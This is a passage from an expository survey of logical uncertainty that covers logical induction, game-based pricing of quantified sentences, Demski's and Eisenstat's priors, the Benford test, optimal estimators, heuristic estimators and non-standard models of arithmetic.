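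The logical induction criterion hardly restricts where in that range the price settles. As an earlier example showed, conditioning on a sentence with one new symbol can move an independent sentence from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, and ten symbols can move it much further. Suppose an inductor's limiting probability for Con(PA) is 1/2, and each new symbol stands for a statement that PA's axioms don't mention. There are 1,024 ways to make the ten statements true or false, so at least one of these patterns has a probability of at most 1/2,048 of holding together with Con(PA). Conditioning on "if PA is consistent, the ten statements have that pattern" lowers the probability of Con(PA) to at most (1/2,048)/(1/2,048 + 1/2), or about 0.1%. Conditioning on a similar sentence that begins "if PA is inconsistent" raises it to at least 99.9%. In both cases, the conditioned prices for sentences without the new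 symbols still form a logical inductor over PA.

An inductor's prices for finite versions of Con(PA) are much more definite. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function f, the price on day n of "no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1. This holds even if f grows extremely fast. If f(n) is a tower of n tens, for example, f(2) is ten billion and f(3) is 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The sentence stays short because it describes how to compute f(n) instead of writing the number out. PA proves each of these sentences, since an enormous but finite search would establish it, and a logical inductor's prices tend to $1 along any list of theorems that a program can write down quickly.

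In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) had found the same pattern in an earlier proposal for prior probabilities. A commenter objected that such a reasoner would have to believe every true sentence. The reply was that the probability of F(n) can go to 1 as n grows while the probability of "every number has F" stays below 1. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

As Garrabrant and colleagues say, a program could treat PA as consistent for proofs of limited length simply by treating every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction. But it would then treat an inconsistent theory as consistent for as long as the contradiction took to find. By contrast, if a fast program lists inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to $1, however long the shortest contradictions are.

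### A program that never stops

Consider a program that checks the proofs in PA one by one and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. It never stops, but PA can't prove this. "The program stops" is equivalent to the negation of Con(PA), so an inductor's limiting probability for it is above 0. Suppose this probability is 30%.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every computable f, the price on day n of "the program stops within f(n) steps" still tends to zero. The inductor assigns a 30% chance that the program eventually stops, but almost no chance that it stops within any period a program could specify. These prices are consistent because, in some models of PA, the program stops after a non-standard number of steps. Traders can't exploit the 30-cent price by selling, because worlds in which the program stops remain plausible forever.

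The same results hold for any program that runs forever if PA can't prove that it does. Other programs are easier to predict. If a fast program lists programs that all stop, or that all provably run forever, a logical inductor learns to predict whether they stop. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced logical induction, takes this as support for a common view among computer scientists that people can usually reason about programs in practice, even though no program can decide in general which programs stop.

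In the difficult case, the inductor's prices are sensible for every bet a finite calculation could settle. The remaining 30% is on an event nobody could observe. Someone who takes "for all numbers" to mean the ordinary numbers will still call that 30% a mistake, since the program does not stop after any ordinary number of steps.

### Becoming certain by checking cases

People often become more confident of a conjecture as they check more cases. In *How much is known about the inference rules of logical*, a LessWrong forum question, Eigil Rischel asks whether logical inductors follow two rules that seem to lie behind this habit. First, learning F(n) should never make "every number has F" less likely. Second, the probability of "every number has F", given that 0, 1, ..., N all have F, should tend to 1 as N grows.

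An inductor's limiting probabilities satisfy the first rule, though its daily prices aren't guaranteed to. Because "every number has F" implies F(n), conditioning the limiting probabilities on F(n) divides the general statement's probability by the probability of F(n). That divisor is at most 1, so the result can't be lower than the original probability.

Donald Hobson answered that logical inductors don't obey the second rule and that no alternative could. They don't obey it because checking ordinary numbers never rules out a non-standard model in which F fails for an extra number. Another reader asked why some traders couldn't specialise in the ordinary numbers. Hobson replied that no formula holds of exactly those numbers. Such a formula would hold of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it held of n, so by the induction axioms it would hold of everything in the model, including the extra numbers.

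A reasoner might assume that all numbers are standard, so this doesn't yet show that every alternative fails. To show that, Hobson uses an argument like Gödel's. Suppose a program's probabilities converge for every sentence, respect "not" and "implies" in the limit, and obey the second rule for every property F. By the same kind of induction Mercier and colleagues used for the Gaifman condition, the program becomes certain of every truth of arithmetic. But PA can describe the program, so there is a sentence T that is true exactly when the program's probability for T does not tend to 1. If T is true, the program becomes certain of it, which makes T false. If T is false, the program becomes certain of "not T", so its probability for T tends to 0, which makes T true. This is essentially the argument for Tarski's theorem, so Hobson's conclusion agrees with the known results.

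Hobson later added a correction, because a more modest rule is easy to satisfy. Suppose F is a property that a finite calculation can check. On day n, a program can give "every number has F" a probability of 1 − 1/n if none of the first n numbers is a counterexample, and change it to 0 once it finds one. This probability tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false, including for Con(PA).

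The drawback, as Hobson says, is that the program gives many false sentences a probability near 1 until it reaches a counterexample. It would have done this with the Mertens conjecture. The program also can't be part of a coherent system of beliefs that converges on every sentence, because no coherent, limit-computable probability distribution gives probability 1 to all true sentences of this kind.

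So Hobson's original answer is right for reasoners whose limiting beliefs are coherent, even if we ask only about properties that a calculation can check. The correction applies to reasoners who give up coherence.

### When every finite window misleads

The counterexample search works because it checks more and more numbers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why the same idea fails for sentences with alternating quantifiers. We might try to bet on "there is an x such that, for every y, R(x, y)" with a ticket that the holder can exchange on day t for one on a finite version, with x and y limited to numbers up to t.

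R can be drawn as a grid with a column for each x and a row for each y, where a square is black if R(x, y) is true. The sentence is true exactly when some column is entirely black. If R(x, y) is x ≥ y, the sentence is false, because no number is at least as large as every number. But on day t we see only columns and rows 0 to t, and the part of column t that we see is entirely black. The finite version is therefore true every day, and the holder can always exchange the ticket for a dollar.

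A cleverer payoff scheme would not solve the problem in general. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no program can give each ticket a daily value that approaches $1 if its sentence is true and $0 if it is false, when the program has to cover sentences with four alternating quantifiers. "The values approach $1" means that for every margin there is a day such that, on every later day, the value is within that margin of $1, which is a statement with three alternating quantifiers. If the scheme worked, a uniform rule would turn every sentence with four into an equivalent sentence with three, and a version of Tarski's theorem rules this out. The same argument excludes schemes that score forecasters on the probabilities they announce.

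No computable payoff scheme works for all sentences of the same form as the twin prime conjecture, which has two alternating quantifiers. Let J be the sentence "for every day there is a later day on which the ticket on J is worth at most 50 cents". If J is true, its ticket's value should approach $1 and eventually stay above 50 cents, which would make J false. If J is false, the value stays above 50 cents from some day on, but it should approach zero.

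### A ticket to play a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose that a ticket should buy a place in a game, adapted from one Hintikka used to explain quantifiers. A *verifier* tries to show that a sentence is true and a *falsifier* tries to show that it is false. If the sentence begins "there is an x", the verifier chooses a finite set of numbers, and the sentence becomes the claim that at least one of them satisfies the rest of the sentence. If it begins "for every x", the falsifier chooses a finite set, and the sentence becomes the claim that all of them do. When no quantifiers remain, a calculation shows whether the claim is true, and the verifier gets $1 if it is.

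In Hintikka's version, players choose single numbers. Allowing finite sets helps a verifier who knows that either 5 or 40 will work but not which one.

In one round on the checkerboard sentence, "there is an x such that, for every y, x ≥ y", the verifier moves first and chooses 5 and 40. The sentence becomes "5 is at least as large as every number, or 40 is". The falsifier answers 41 to both parts, which leaves "5 ≥ 41 or 40 ≥ 41". This is false, so the ticket pays nothing. The falsifier can win every round by adding one to the verifier's largest number. The windows gave the wrong answer because the largest x in view always matched the largest y, whereas in the game the falsifier chooses y after seeing x.

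For the twin prime conjecture, the falsifier moves first. If the falsifier chooses 10 and 100, the verifier must find a pair of twin primes above each, and can answer with 101 and 103 for both. If the conjecture is true, the verifier can always win by searching upwards until it finds a pair.

The price of a ticket is what traders will pay for the verifier's side of the game. It therefore reflects how likely they think they are to win, which can differ from how likely they think the sentence is to be true. Consider this sentence:

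For every program x there is a number y such that, for every z, either x stops within y steps or x has not stopped after z steps.

The sentence is true, because y can be the number of steps x takes if x stops, and any number if it never does. But to always win, a verifier would need a program that computes a suitable y from x. Running x for y steps would then show whether x ever stops, which no program can determine for every x. Choosing a finite set of values for y doesn't help, because the largest would have to be a suitable y. Someone certain that the sentence is true might therefore pay very little for the ticket.

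This fits the *constructive* view of mathematics, on which "there is a y" means that we have a way to find one. On that view the sentence about programs is not established, because establishing it would require a way to decide, for every program, whether it stops. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a sentence constructively true if some program for the verifier beats every program for the falsifier, and constructively false if the reverse holds. The sentence about programs is neither, because no verifier program beats every falsifier program, and any fixed opening by the falsifier loses to a verifier program that happens to have the right numbers stored.

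### Prices in the game market

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh build a market for these tickets in which the traders are fast programs with limited budgets, much as in logical induction. Each trader also supplies a program to play its games. The market sets each price so that traders buy equal numbers of tickets on a sentence and its negation, then plays the two sides' programs against each other. The market therefore wins as many games as it loses, so no trader can take unlimited money from it. Since traders submit separate orders for each sentence, the market can set prices one at a time without using Brouwer's theorem.

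They argue that the price of every constructively true sentence tends to $1 in this market. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying tickets for less than $1 and winning the games.

The argument has a gap, because the rules let a player pass indefinitely while it computes a move. Suppose a trader buys a ticket on Con(PA). The falsifier loses whichever numbers it chooses, because none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1. But if it passes forever, the game never ends and the trader never collects the dollar.

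No change to the rules can save the full result if a program computes the prices. Let J now be the sentence "for every day there is a later day on which J costs at most 50 cents in this market". If J is true, the verifier can win by searching for such a day, so the price should tend to $1, which makes J false. If J is false, the falsifier can win by naming a day after which the price stays above 50 cents, so the price should tend to zero, which makes J true. A deadline for each move would prevent stalling, but a verifier who needed a long search could then run out of time.

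The game is still a reasonable bet between people who agree to keep playing. Another practical difficulty, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh discuss, is that playing well may be more expensive for one side than for the other. A verifier who needs a week of computing to find a winning number will pay less for the ticket, even if the sentence is certainly true. They suggest a separate market for programs that play the game, so that traders can add the program's price back to the ticket price when estimating a probability.

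### Two complaints about logical induction

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present their market as an alternative to logical induction, which they say ignores the structure of quantified sentences. In particular, they say logical induction gives no account of how the probability of "some number has F" relates to the probabilities of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on.

For every n, PA proves that if one of 0, 1, ..., n has F, then some number does. A program can write these implications down quickly, so a logical inductor learns to price "some number has F" on day n at least about as high as "one of 0, 1, ..., n has F".

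Logical induction sets no bound in the other direction, so the price of "some number has F" can stay well above the prices of all the finite versions, as it does when F means "codes a proof of 0 = 1". Eliminating that gap for every F would mean satisfying the Gaifman condition, which no coherent, limit-computable probability over PA can do. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their market's limiting prices wouldn't satisfy it either.

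They also complain that logical induction takes a theory such as PA as given and doesn't explain why a reasoner should trust it. They would like an explanation such as "because formal theories make a lot of money on the market". In their market, finite calculations determine the payoffs, and a trader that relies on PA's proofs gains influence only by winning games. They suggest measuring a theory's strength by the most money a trader could make by following it.

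## Other standards for judging beliefs about unproved statements

Logical induction judges a reasoner's probabilities by whether a fast trader could keep profiting from them. Some other theories of logical uncertainty compare the probabilities with how often similar sentences are true, or with the guesses of rival programs. Others count the rewards a reasoner collects, or check whether it has taken account of the arguments it has seen. These standards differ on which beliefs count as mistakes, and several of them don't apply to independent sentences.

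### Drawing sentences at random

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, describes a random process that builds a theory by drawing sentences one at a time, short ones more often than long ones, and discarding any that contradict the sentences it has already kept. Demski defines the probability of a sentence as the chance that the process ever keeps it. To get probabilities over PA, we can put PA's axioms into the theory before the first draw.

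Suppose, for example, that the only sentences are A, "not A", "A and B" and "not (A and B)", and each draw is equally likely to produce any of the four. If the first draw is A or "A and B", the process will keep A. If it is "not A", the process will never keep A. If it is "not (A and B)", then A and "not A" are equally likely to come up next. The probability of A is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8, and similar reasoning gives "A and B" a probability of 3/8. A is more probable than its negation because two of the four sentences imply A and only one implies "not A".

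These probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts anything the process has kept, so the process eventually keeps it. The process also keeps exactly one of A and "not A", so their probabilities add up to 1.

No program can run the process exactly, since it would have to detect every contradiction. But a program can repeat the process with longer and longer searches for contradictions. The proportion of runs that keep A then converges to A's probability, so Demski's prior is limit-computable. The program treats a theorem like any other sentence until its searches are long enough to find the proof. Its provisional probabilities for theorems can therefore be below 1, but no test ensures that they are reasonable.

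Demski acknowledges that under his prior, seeing more and more instances of a general law doesn't bring its probability to 1, whereas it does under some of the priors in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. His prior also seems to be bad at learning frequencies. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* examines a later version that draws programs instead of sentences. Each program lists sentences, so a single draw can add infinitely many axioms. Suppose this version has to predict a sequence of facts that are true 30% of the time and otherwise unpredictable. A program that answers for every fact survives only if it is right every time. After 100 facts, the surviving programs of this kind have less than 10⁻²⁶ of the weight that all programs of this kind had at the start, even if each answer had a 30% chance of being "true". A program that lists nothing about the first 100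 facts and begins with the 101st has made no mistakes, and it needs only a few extra bits to specify where to begin. Such programs therefore keep far more weight and dominate the prediction for fact 101, although their answers don't reflect the first 100 facts.

The argument is a sketch with an acknowledged gap, because programs that answer only occasionally might let the prior avoid the problem. The post calls this very unlikely and predicts a similar problem for Demski's original version.

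### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, make learning frequencies the main requirement. Their example is the fast-growing sequence 3 ↑ⁿ 3. The first number is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Probably nobody will ever find its first digit.

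All these numbers are powers of 3, and about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1. A number begins with a 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀ 2, about 0.30103, and for powers of 3 the fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is a case of Benford's law, which gives the frequencies of first digits in many collections of numbers. A program passes the *Benford test* if it computes its probability for each statement "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1" within a fixed time limit, and these probabilities tend to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

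A program could pass by storing the number 0.30103, so Garrabrant and colleagues generalise the test to every list of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. They call such a list an *irreducible pattern* with probability p. The theory must prove or refute every sentence on it, and a fast program must be able to recognise its members. No fast program may pick out a part of the list where the frequency of theorems stays away from p. More exactly, there must be a constant c such that, for any selecting program k bits long, the frequency r among the first m sentences it selects satisfies

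|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m

The bound shrinks as fast as it can without excluding real coin tosses. It is looser for longer programs because there are more of them, and some would pick out unusual runs of tosses by chance.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm and prove that, on every irreducible pattern with probability p, its probabilities tend to p. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in a later version of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, describe it as a search for a reference class, the group of cases to compare a new one with. For each candidate probability, the algorithm looks for simple classes that contain the sentence and checks how often the members already settled are theorems. It also looks for smaller classes within these that have a different frequency, since they would be a better guide. It then chooses the probability that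 does best on these checks. For the Nth sentence this takes at most about N⁴ × T × log T steps, where T is the time limit for the programs it consults.

The theorem doesn't prove that the algorithm passes the original Benford test, because nobody has proved that the first digits of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 form an irreducible pattern. It also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are coherent. The algorithm gives each sentence only one probability, so what it learns about a theorem A can affect only later sentences with the same meaning. When A is a theorem, the probabilities for A, "not not A", "not not not not A" and so on tend to 1, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't know whether they converge when A is independent. They asked whether any program could pass the generalised test and also approach a coherent assignment. Logical induction later combined frequency learning with coherence in the limit.

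### Treating proofs as evidence

A coherent reasoner can't learn from a proof, because it already gives every theorem probability 1. A reasoner could learn from proofs if it started with computable probabilities that respect only "not", "and" and "or", and conditioned on each theorem as somebody proved it. Demski found this attractive because a reasoner planning for a proof that might be found would want to respond to it this way.

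In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can push such a reasoner's belief in an independent sentence up and down at will, without saying anything false. The simplest version of the argument, which is mostly Garrabrant's, assumes that the reasoner gives every theorem a probability above 0. Let x be any sentence the reasoner is unsure of.

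1. Some theorem t has a probability of at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence, being the negation of a theorem, would have one below 1/2. A program could then use the reasoner's probabilities to sort theorems from refutable sentences.

2. No program can do this, even if it may put independent sentences in either pile. Let G say that the program puts G in the refutable pile. If it does, PA can verify this by calculation, so G is a theorem and belongs in the other pile. If it doesn't, PA refutes G, which is again in the wrong pile.

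3. Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". The adversary proves this implication to the reasoner, which rules out the case where x is true and t is false. At least half of x's probability was in that case, so the odds in favour of x fall by at least half.

For instance, suppose x has probability 0.5, and t has probability 0.4 given x. Then "x and t" has probability 0.2, and "x and not t" has 0.3. Ruling out "x and not t" lowers the probability of x to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The adversary can then find another theorem and do the same again. Starting from even odds, ten rounds bring the probability of x below 0.1%. Doing the same to "not x" pushes it back up, and if x is independent this can go on forever. The adversary can also make the reasoner almost certain that a theorem is false, as long as nobody has proved it yet.

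Mathematicians sometimes reason this way. The axiom of choice implies that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski theorem). Someone who learns this may reasonably come to doubt the axiom. Demski's adversary exploits the same kind of inference, using surprising consequences that all turn out to be theorems anyway.

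Conditioning on "t has a proof" instead of on t changes which sentences the adversary can affect, but it doesn't solve the problem. Demski worries less about a malicious adversary than about reasoners who mislead themselves by the order in which they look for proofs. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski later called it "highly questionable" to model bounded rationality with this kind of reasoner.

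### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that withstands the adversary. Eisenstat keeps Demski's random draws, but their order represents the order in which the reasoner will hear sentences announced. The process discards a sentence only if the rules for "not", "and" and "or" are enough to show that it contradicts earlier ones. When the reasoner hears a theorem, it conditions on "this is the next sentence announced", which is a stronger condition than the theorem being true.

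The pool of four sentences shows the difference. A starts with a probability of 5/8. If somebody then announces "not (A and B)", a reasoner who conditions only on the truth of this sentence lowers A's probability to (2/8)/(5/8), or 40%. That calculation includes sequences that begin with "not A" and have "not (A and B)" later. Eisenstat's reasoner conditions on "not (A and B)" having come first, which excludes those sequences. A and "not A" are then equally likely to come next, so A's probability is 50%.

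However many theorems the adversary has announced, the next sentence drawn might be A, unless those theorems rule it out. So the probability of A can't fall below the chance of drawing A in a single draw, or rise above 1 minus the chance of drawing "not A". In the example, these limits are 1/4 and 3/4.

The probabilities also converge. We can choose a large finite set of undecided sentences, including A and "not A", such that the draws will almost certainly decide A before producing any undecided sentence outside the set. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the sentences in the set, so after some point the announcements rule out no more of these assignments. Later theorems then hardly change the probability of A. If the announcements eventually include every theorem of PA, the limit is a coherent probability over PA and doesn't depend on the order of the announcements.

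Eisenstat's prior can be computed to any accuracy, unlike Demski's. Checking a finite list of sentences against the rules for "not", "and" and "or" can take exponentially long, but it always finishes.

Readers of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, an illustrated version of the argument, pointed out how weak its protection is for most sentences. The chances of drawing each sentence add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. For every other sentence, the limits allow the reasoner's probability to swing between 1% and 99%, though convergence means it can't do so forever. The reasoner also never suspects biased selection, so even after hearing a thousand theorems chosen to count against A, it expects the next one to come from the same random process as before.

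*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to let the prior learn which rules the announcements follow, instead of building in the rules for "not", "and" and "or". Its method samples programs that accept or reject lists of sentences and drops those that reject what has been announced. However, a rule may eventually reject both a sentence and its negation, and the post doesn't fully solve this problem.

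### Average error against other fast programs

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet about a licence plate. A friend offers you ten to one that 7,614,829 is not prime. You can't test the number in your head, but you can see that it is odd and that neither 3 nor 5 divides it. Since 1/ln 7,614,829 is about 0.06, the chance that it is prime is about 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or 22% (24% without the early rounding). The bet is worth taking at those odds, even though you will lose it because the number equals 271 × 28,099.

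Kosoy evaluates such guesses over a whole distribution of questions by squaring the difference between each guess and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no) and taking the average. If 22% of similar numbers are prime, always guessing 22% gives an average squared error of about 0.17. Always guessing 50% gives 0.25, and always saying "not prime" gives 0.22. A polynomial-time program is an *optimal estimator* if no other polynomial-time program has a lower average error, apart from a difference that vanishes as the questions get larger. (For primes, 22% suits someone doing mental arithmetic. Fast programs can test exactly whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator has to be almost always right.)

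Kosoy proves that optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are calibrated, they add for mutually exclusive possibilities, and they multiply for properties between which no fast program can detect a dependence. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same answers on average. By contrast, two logical inductors can forever assign different probabilities to a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

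Optimal estimators exist for any problem if the programs may use *advice*, a short string of hints for each size of question. The hints may be slow or even impossible to compute. Advice is unnecessary when a program can generate random questions with reliable answers. For instance, a program can choose two large random primes, multiply them, and check whether the smaller one ends in 3. Another program, given only the product, would have to factor it to find out. Kosoy's estimator generates many such questions, tries all short programs on them, and uses the one with the lowest error. If no fast program finds a useful pattern, its estimates will be close to 25%, because large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often.

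The method fails when there is only one question of each size, such as "digit number 10ⁿ of pi is a 7". For each n, either the program that always says yes or the one that always says no makes no error. An optimal estimator has to match both programs, so it would have to predict the digits almost perfectly. If no fast program can do that, no optimal estimator exists for this list. If the digits are unpredictable, a logical inductor's probabilities on the same list tend to 1/10, because a trader has to make money over the whole list and can't switch each day to whichever constant answer is right.

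Kosoy deliberately leaves out many mathematical claims. A direct test will settle the bet on the licence plate within a known time, but nobody can say in advance how long it would take to settle a bet on whether there are odd perfect numbers (odd numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors). The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory don't settle it, so it is unclear what could ever decide a bet on it.

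### Promises and rewards

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) judge choices instead of probabilities. In each of a series of decisions, an agent chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent competes with a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round.

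The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be higher than its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by taking the actions it recommends, and the total reward from these tests must fall further and further below the total the hypothesis predicted.

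Suppose that in round t one option pays the binary digit of pi in position 2ᵗ, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays a stated amount that varies from round to round. The hypothesis "take the stated amount" always earns what it promises, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least the stated amount. If nobody can predict the digits, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 earns more than it promises on average, so the estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for every number below 1/2. The agent's rewards have to support these estimates, so in nearly all rounds it must take the digit when the stated amount is below 1/2 and the stated amount when it is above 1/2.

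Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. The hypothesis that promises the highest reward chooses the option, pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses can't bid more than they have, so one that promises too much soon runs out of money. Each also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(t × i²) for hypothesis number i in round t. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it can always eventually afford to bid again. The total paid to all hypotheses grows slowly, reaching about 24 after a million rounds, which limits the agent's average overestimate to about 0.00002. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

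The standard also works when the reward depends on the agent itself. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Requiring a logically omniscient agent to choose the better option leads to a contradiction, because whichever option it chose, the other would have been better. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to choose the first option, because the second gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

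In exchange, the agent's beliefs have much less structure. For each decision, it gives an estimate only for the option it chooses, so it doesn't assign probabilities to A and "not A" that could add up to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger version could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. Their standard also tests nothing unless somebody pays a reward each round, and no one could reliably pay out on PA's consistency.

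### Arguments that fall short of proof

Mathematicians often have a heuristic reason to believe a conjecture, separate from any proof or record of past cases. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of twin primes. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know of no connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", we can multiply the probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs below N. That number grows without limit as N increases, so there should be infinitely many pairs.

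The argument can change when somebody notices a connection. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers that chance, and together these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The only primes of the form x and x + 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Without that observation, the same reasoning predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. Christiano and colleagues stress that this probability accounts for bad luck but not for the chance of having overlooked a connection.

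They still consider such arguments very useful. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 articles on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a similar argument for Fermat's last theorem, which Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave in 1971, long before the theorem was proved.

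A logical inductor might learn to trust these arguments after seeing them make good predictions, but noticing one wouldn't automatically change its price for the twin prime conjecture. Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess in light of them. It plays the same role for these arguments as a proof checker does for proofs. They ask it to meet six conditions:

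- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates (and likewise for multiples).
- If an argument includes a proof that a quantity is at least 0, so is the estimate.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects two quantities, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

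Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that meets all six, even for simple electronic circuits. They describe a circuit with three input bits that outputs 1 for two of the eight possible inputs, or 25% of the time. Treating all the gates as unrelated gives 30/64, or about 47%, which is too high because two of the gates share an input. Their best general method can account for such connections, but it sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

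Even an ideal estimator could be misled by a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this, much as Demski's adversary does. Christiano and colleagues therefore want an estimator that, once it has seen a good argument, keeps its estimate near the right value whatever misleading arguments it also sees.

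Christiano, Hilton and colleagues add in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information about the digits, the estimator counts each as 4.5, so its estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true value, 78. Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90 on average, because if it expected a rise, it should already have raised the estimate.

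An estimator could satisfy this condition by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case, without estimating anything else well. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider requiring an estimator's errors to average out over a known collection of problems. For one natural collection, they show that finding a linear estimator of this kind is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, which no known program can do quickly.

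The Alignment Research Center, the AI safety group behind this work, has since narrowed its goal. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it set out to estimate a neural network's behaviour more accurately than by running the network on random inputs. By 2026 it had succeeded for wide networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports better estimates of their average output, made without running the networks. Trained networks are much harder. In the centre's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, matching random sampling on one with 432 parameters would count as "a major research breakthrough".

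### The standards side by side

| Standard | What settles a claim | Can a program meet it? | What notion of truth it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's prior | Consistency with the axioms and the sentences already drawn | Only in the limit | Membership in a randomly built completion |
| Generalised Benford test | A proof or refutation | Yes, within a set time | Provability, for sentences that the theory decides |
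| Eisenstat's prior | An announcement of the sentence or its negation | Yes, to any accuracy | Only the rules for "not", "and" and "or" |
| Optimal estimators | The correct answer to each question | For some problems, and for all with advice | A definite answer to every question |
| Bounded inductive rationality | The reward received | Yes, with slightly more time than its rivals | None beyond the rewards themselves |
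| Heuristic estimators | A proof, with other arguments open to revision | No known program meets all six conditions | A definite value for every quantity |

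## When the axioms do not fix what a statement is about

It is clear what a bet on a digit of pi is about. The continuum hypothesis is harder because it is a claim about all sets, and we have to know whether "all sets" refers to one definite thing before we ask how likely the hypothesis is. The same doubt arises for whole numbers, since axioms like PA's always fit more than one structure.

### Numbers that no list of axioms excludes

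We can add a new name, c, to the language of arithmetic and add to PA the infinitely many axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ S0, c ≠ SS0 and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the new axioms, say the first thousand. But PA and those thousand axioms are all true of the ordinary numbers if c names 5,000, so they can't lead to a contradiction, and neither can the full set. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA with the new axioms therefore has a model, in which c differs from 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. Logicians call this a *compactness* argument.

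More axioms wouldn't help. If we start from the set of all true sentences of arithmetic instead of PA, the same argument gives a non-standard model that agrees with the ordinary numbers on every sentence of arithmetic and still contains an extra number.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* (2012) works out what the extra numbers must be like. There is a number after c and a number before it, and so on, forming a row that is endless in both directions. The number c + c is larger than everything in that row, so it belongs to a later row. Either c or c − 1 is twice some number, and that number belongs to an earlier row. There is also a row between any two rows. A non-standard model whose objects we can list therefore looks like the ordinary numbers followed by one row for each rational number.

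PA's induction axioms do rule out some kinds of extra objects. Suppose three extra objects formed a loop, so that x = SSSx for each of them. The formula x ≠ SSSx holds of 0, because 0 is not a successor. It holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, because different numbers have different successors. By induction it holds of everything, so there are no such loops. But each induction axiom covers only a property that some formula expresses, and no formula holds of exactly the ordinary numbers.

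The axioms don't settle how many objects there are. By the *Löwenheim–Skolem theorem*, a theory whose symbols we can list has models of every infinite size if it has any infinite model. So PA has models with more numbers than an infinite list could hold, and set theory, if it is consistent, has a model whose sets would all fit in such a list.

A countable model of set theory is surprising, because set theory proves that the real numbers can't be listed. *Models and Reality* (Putnam, 1980) repeats the explanation that the logician Thoralf Skolem gave in 1922. A list of the real numbers is itself a set, which pairs whole numbers with reals. The model's real numbers can be listed, but the set that lists them is outside the model, so the sentence "there is no list of the real numbers" is true in the model.

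### Induction over all collections

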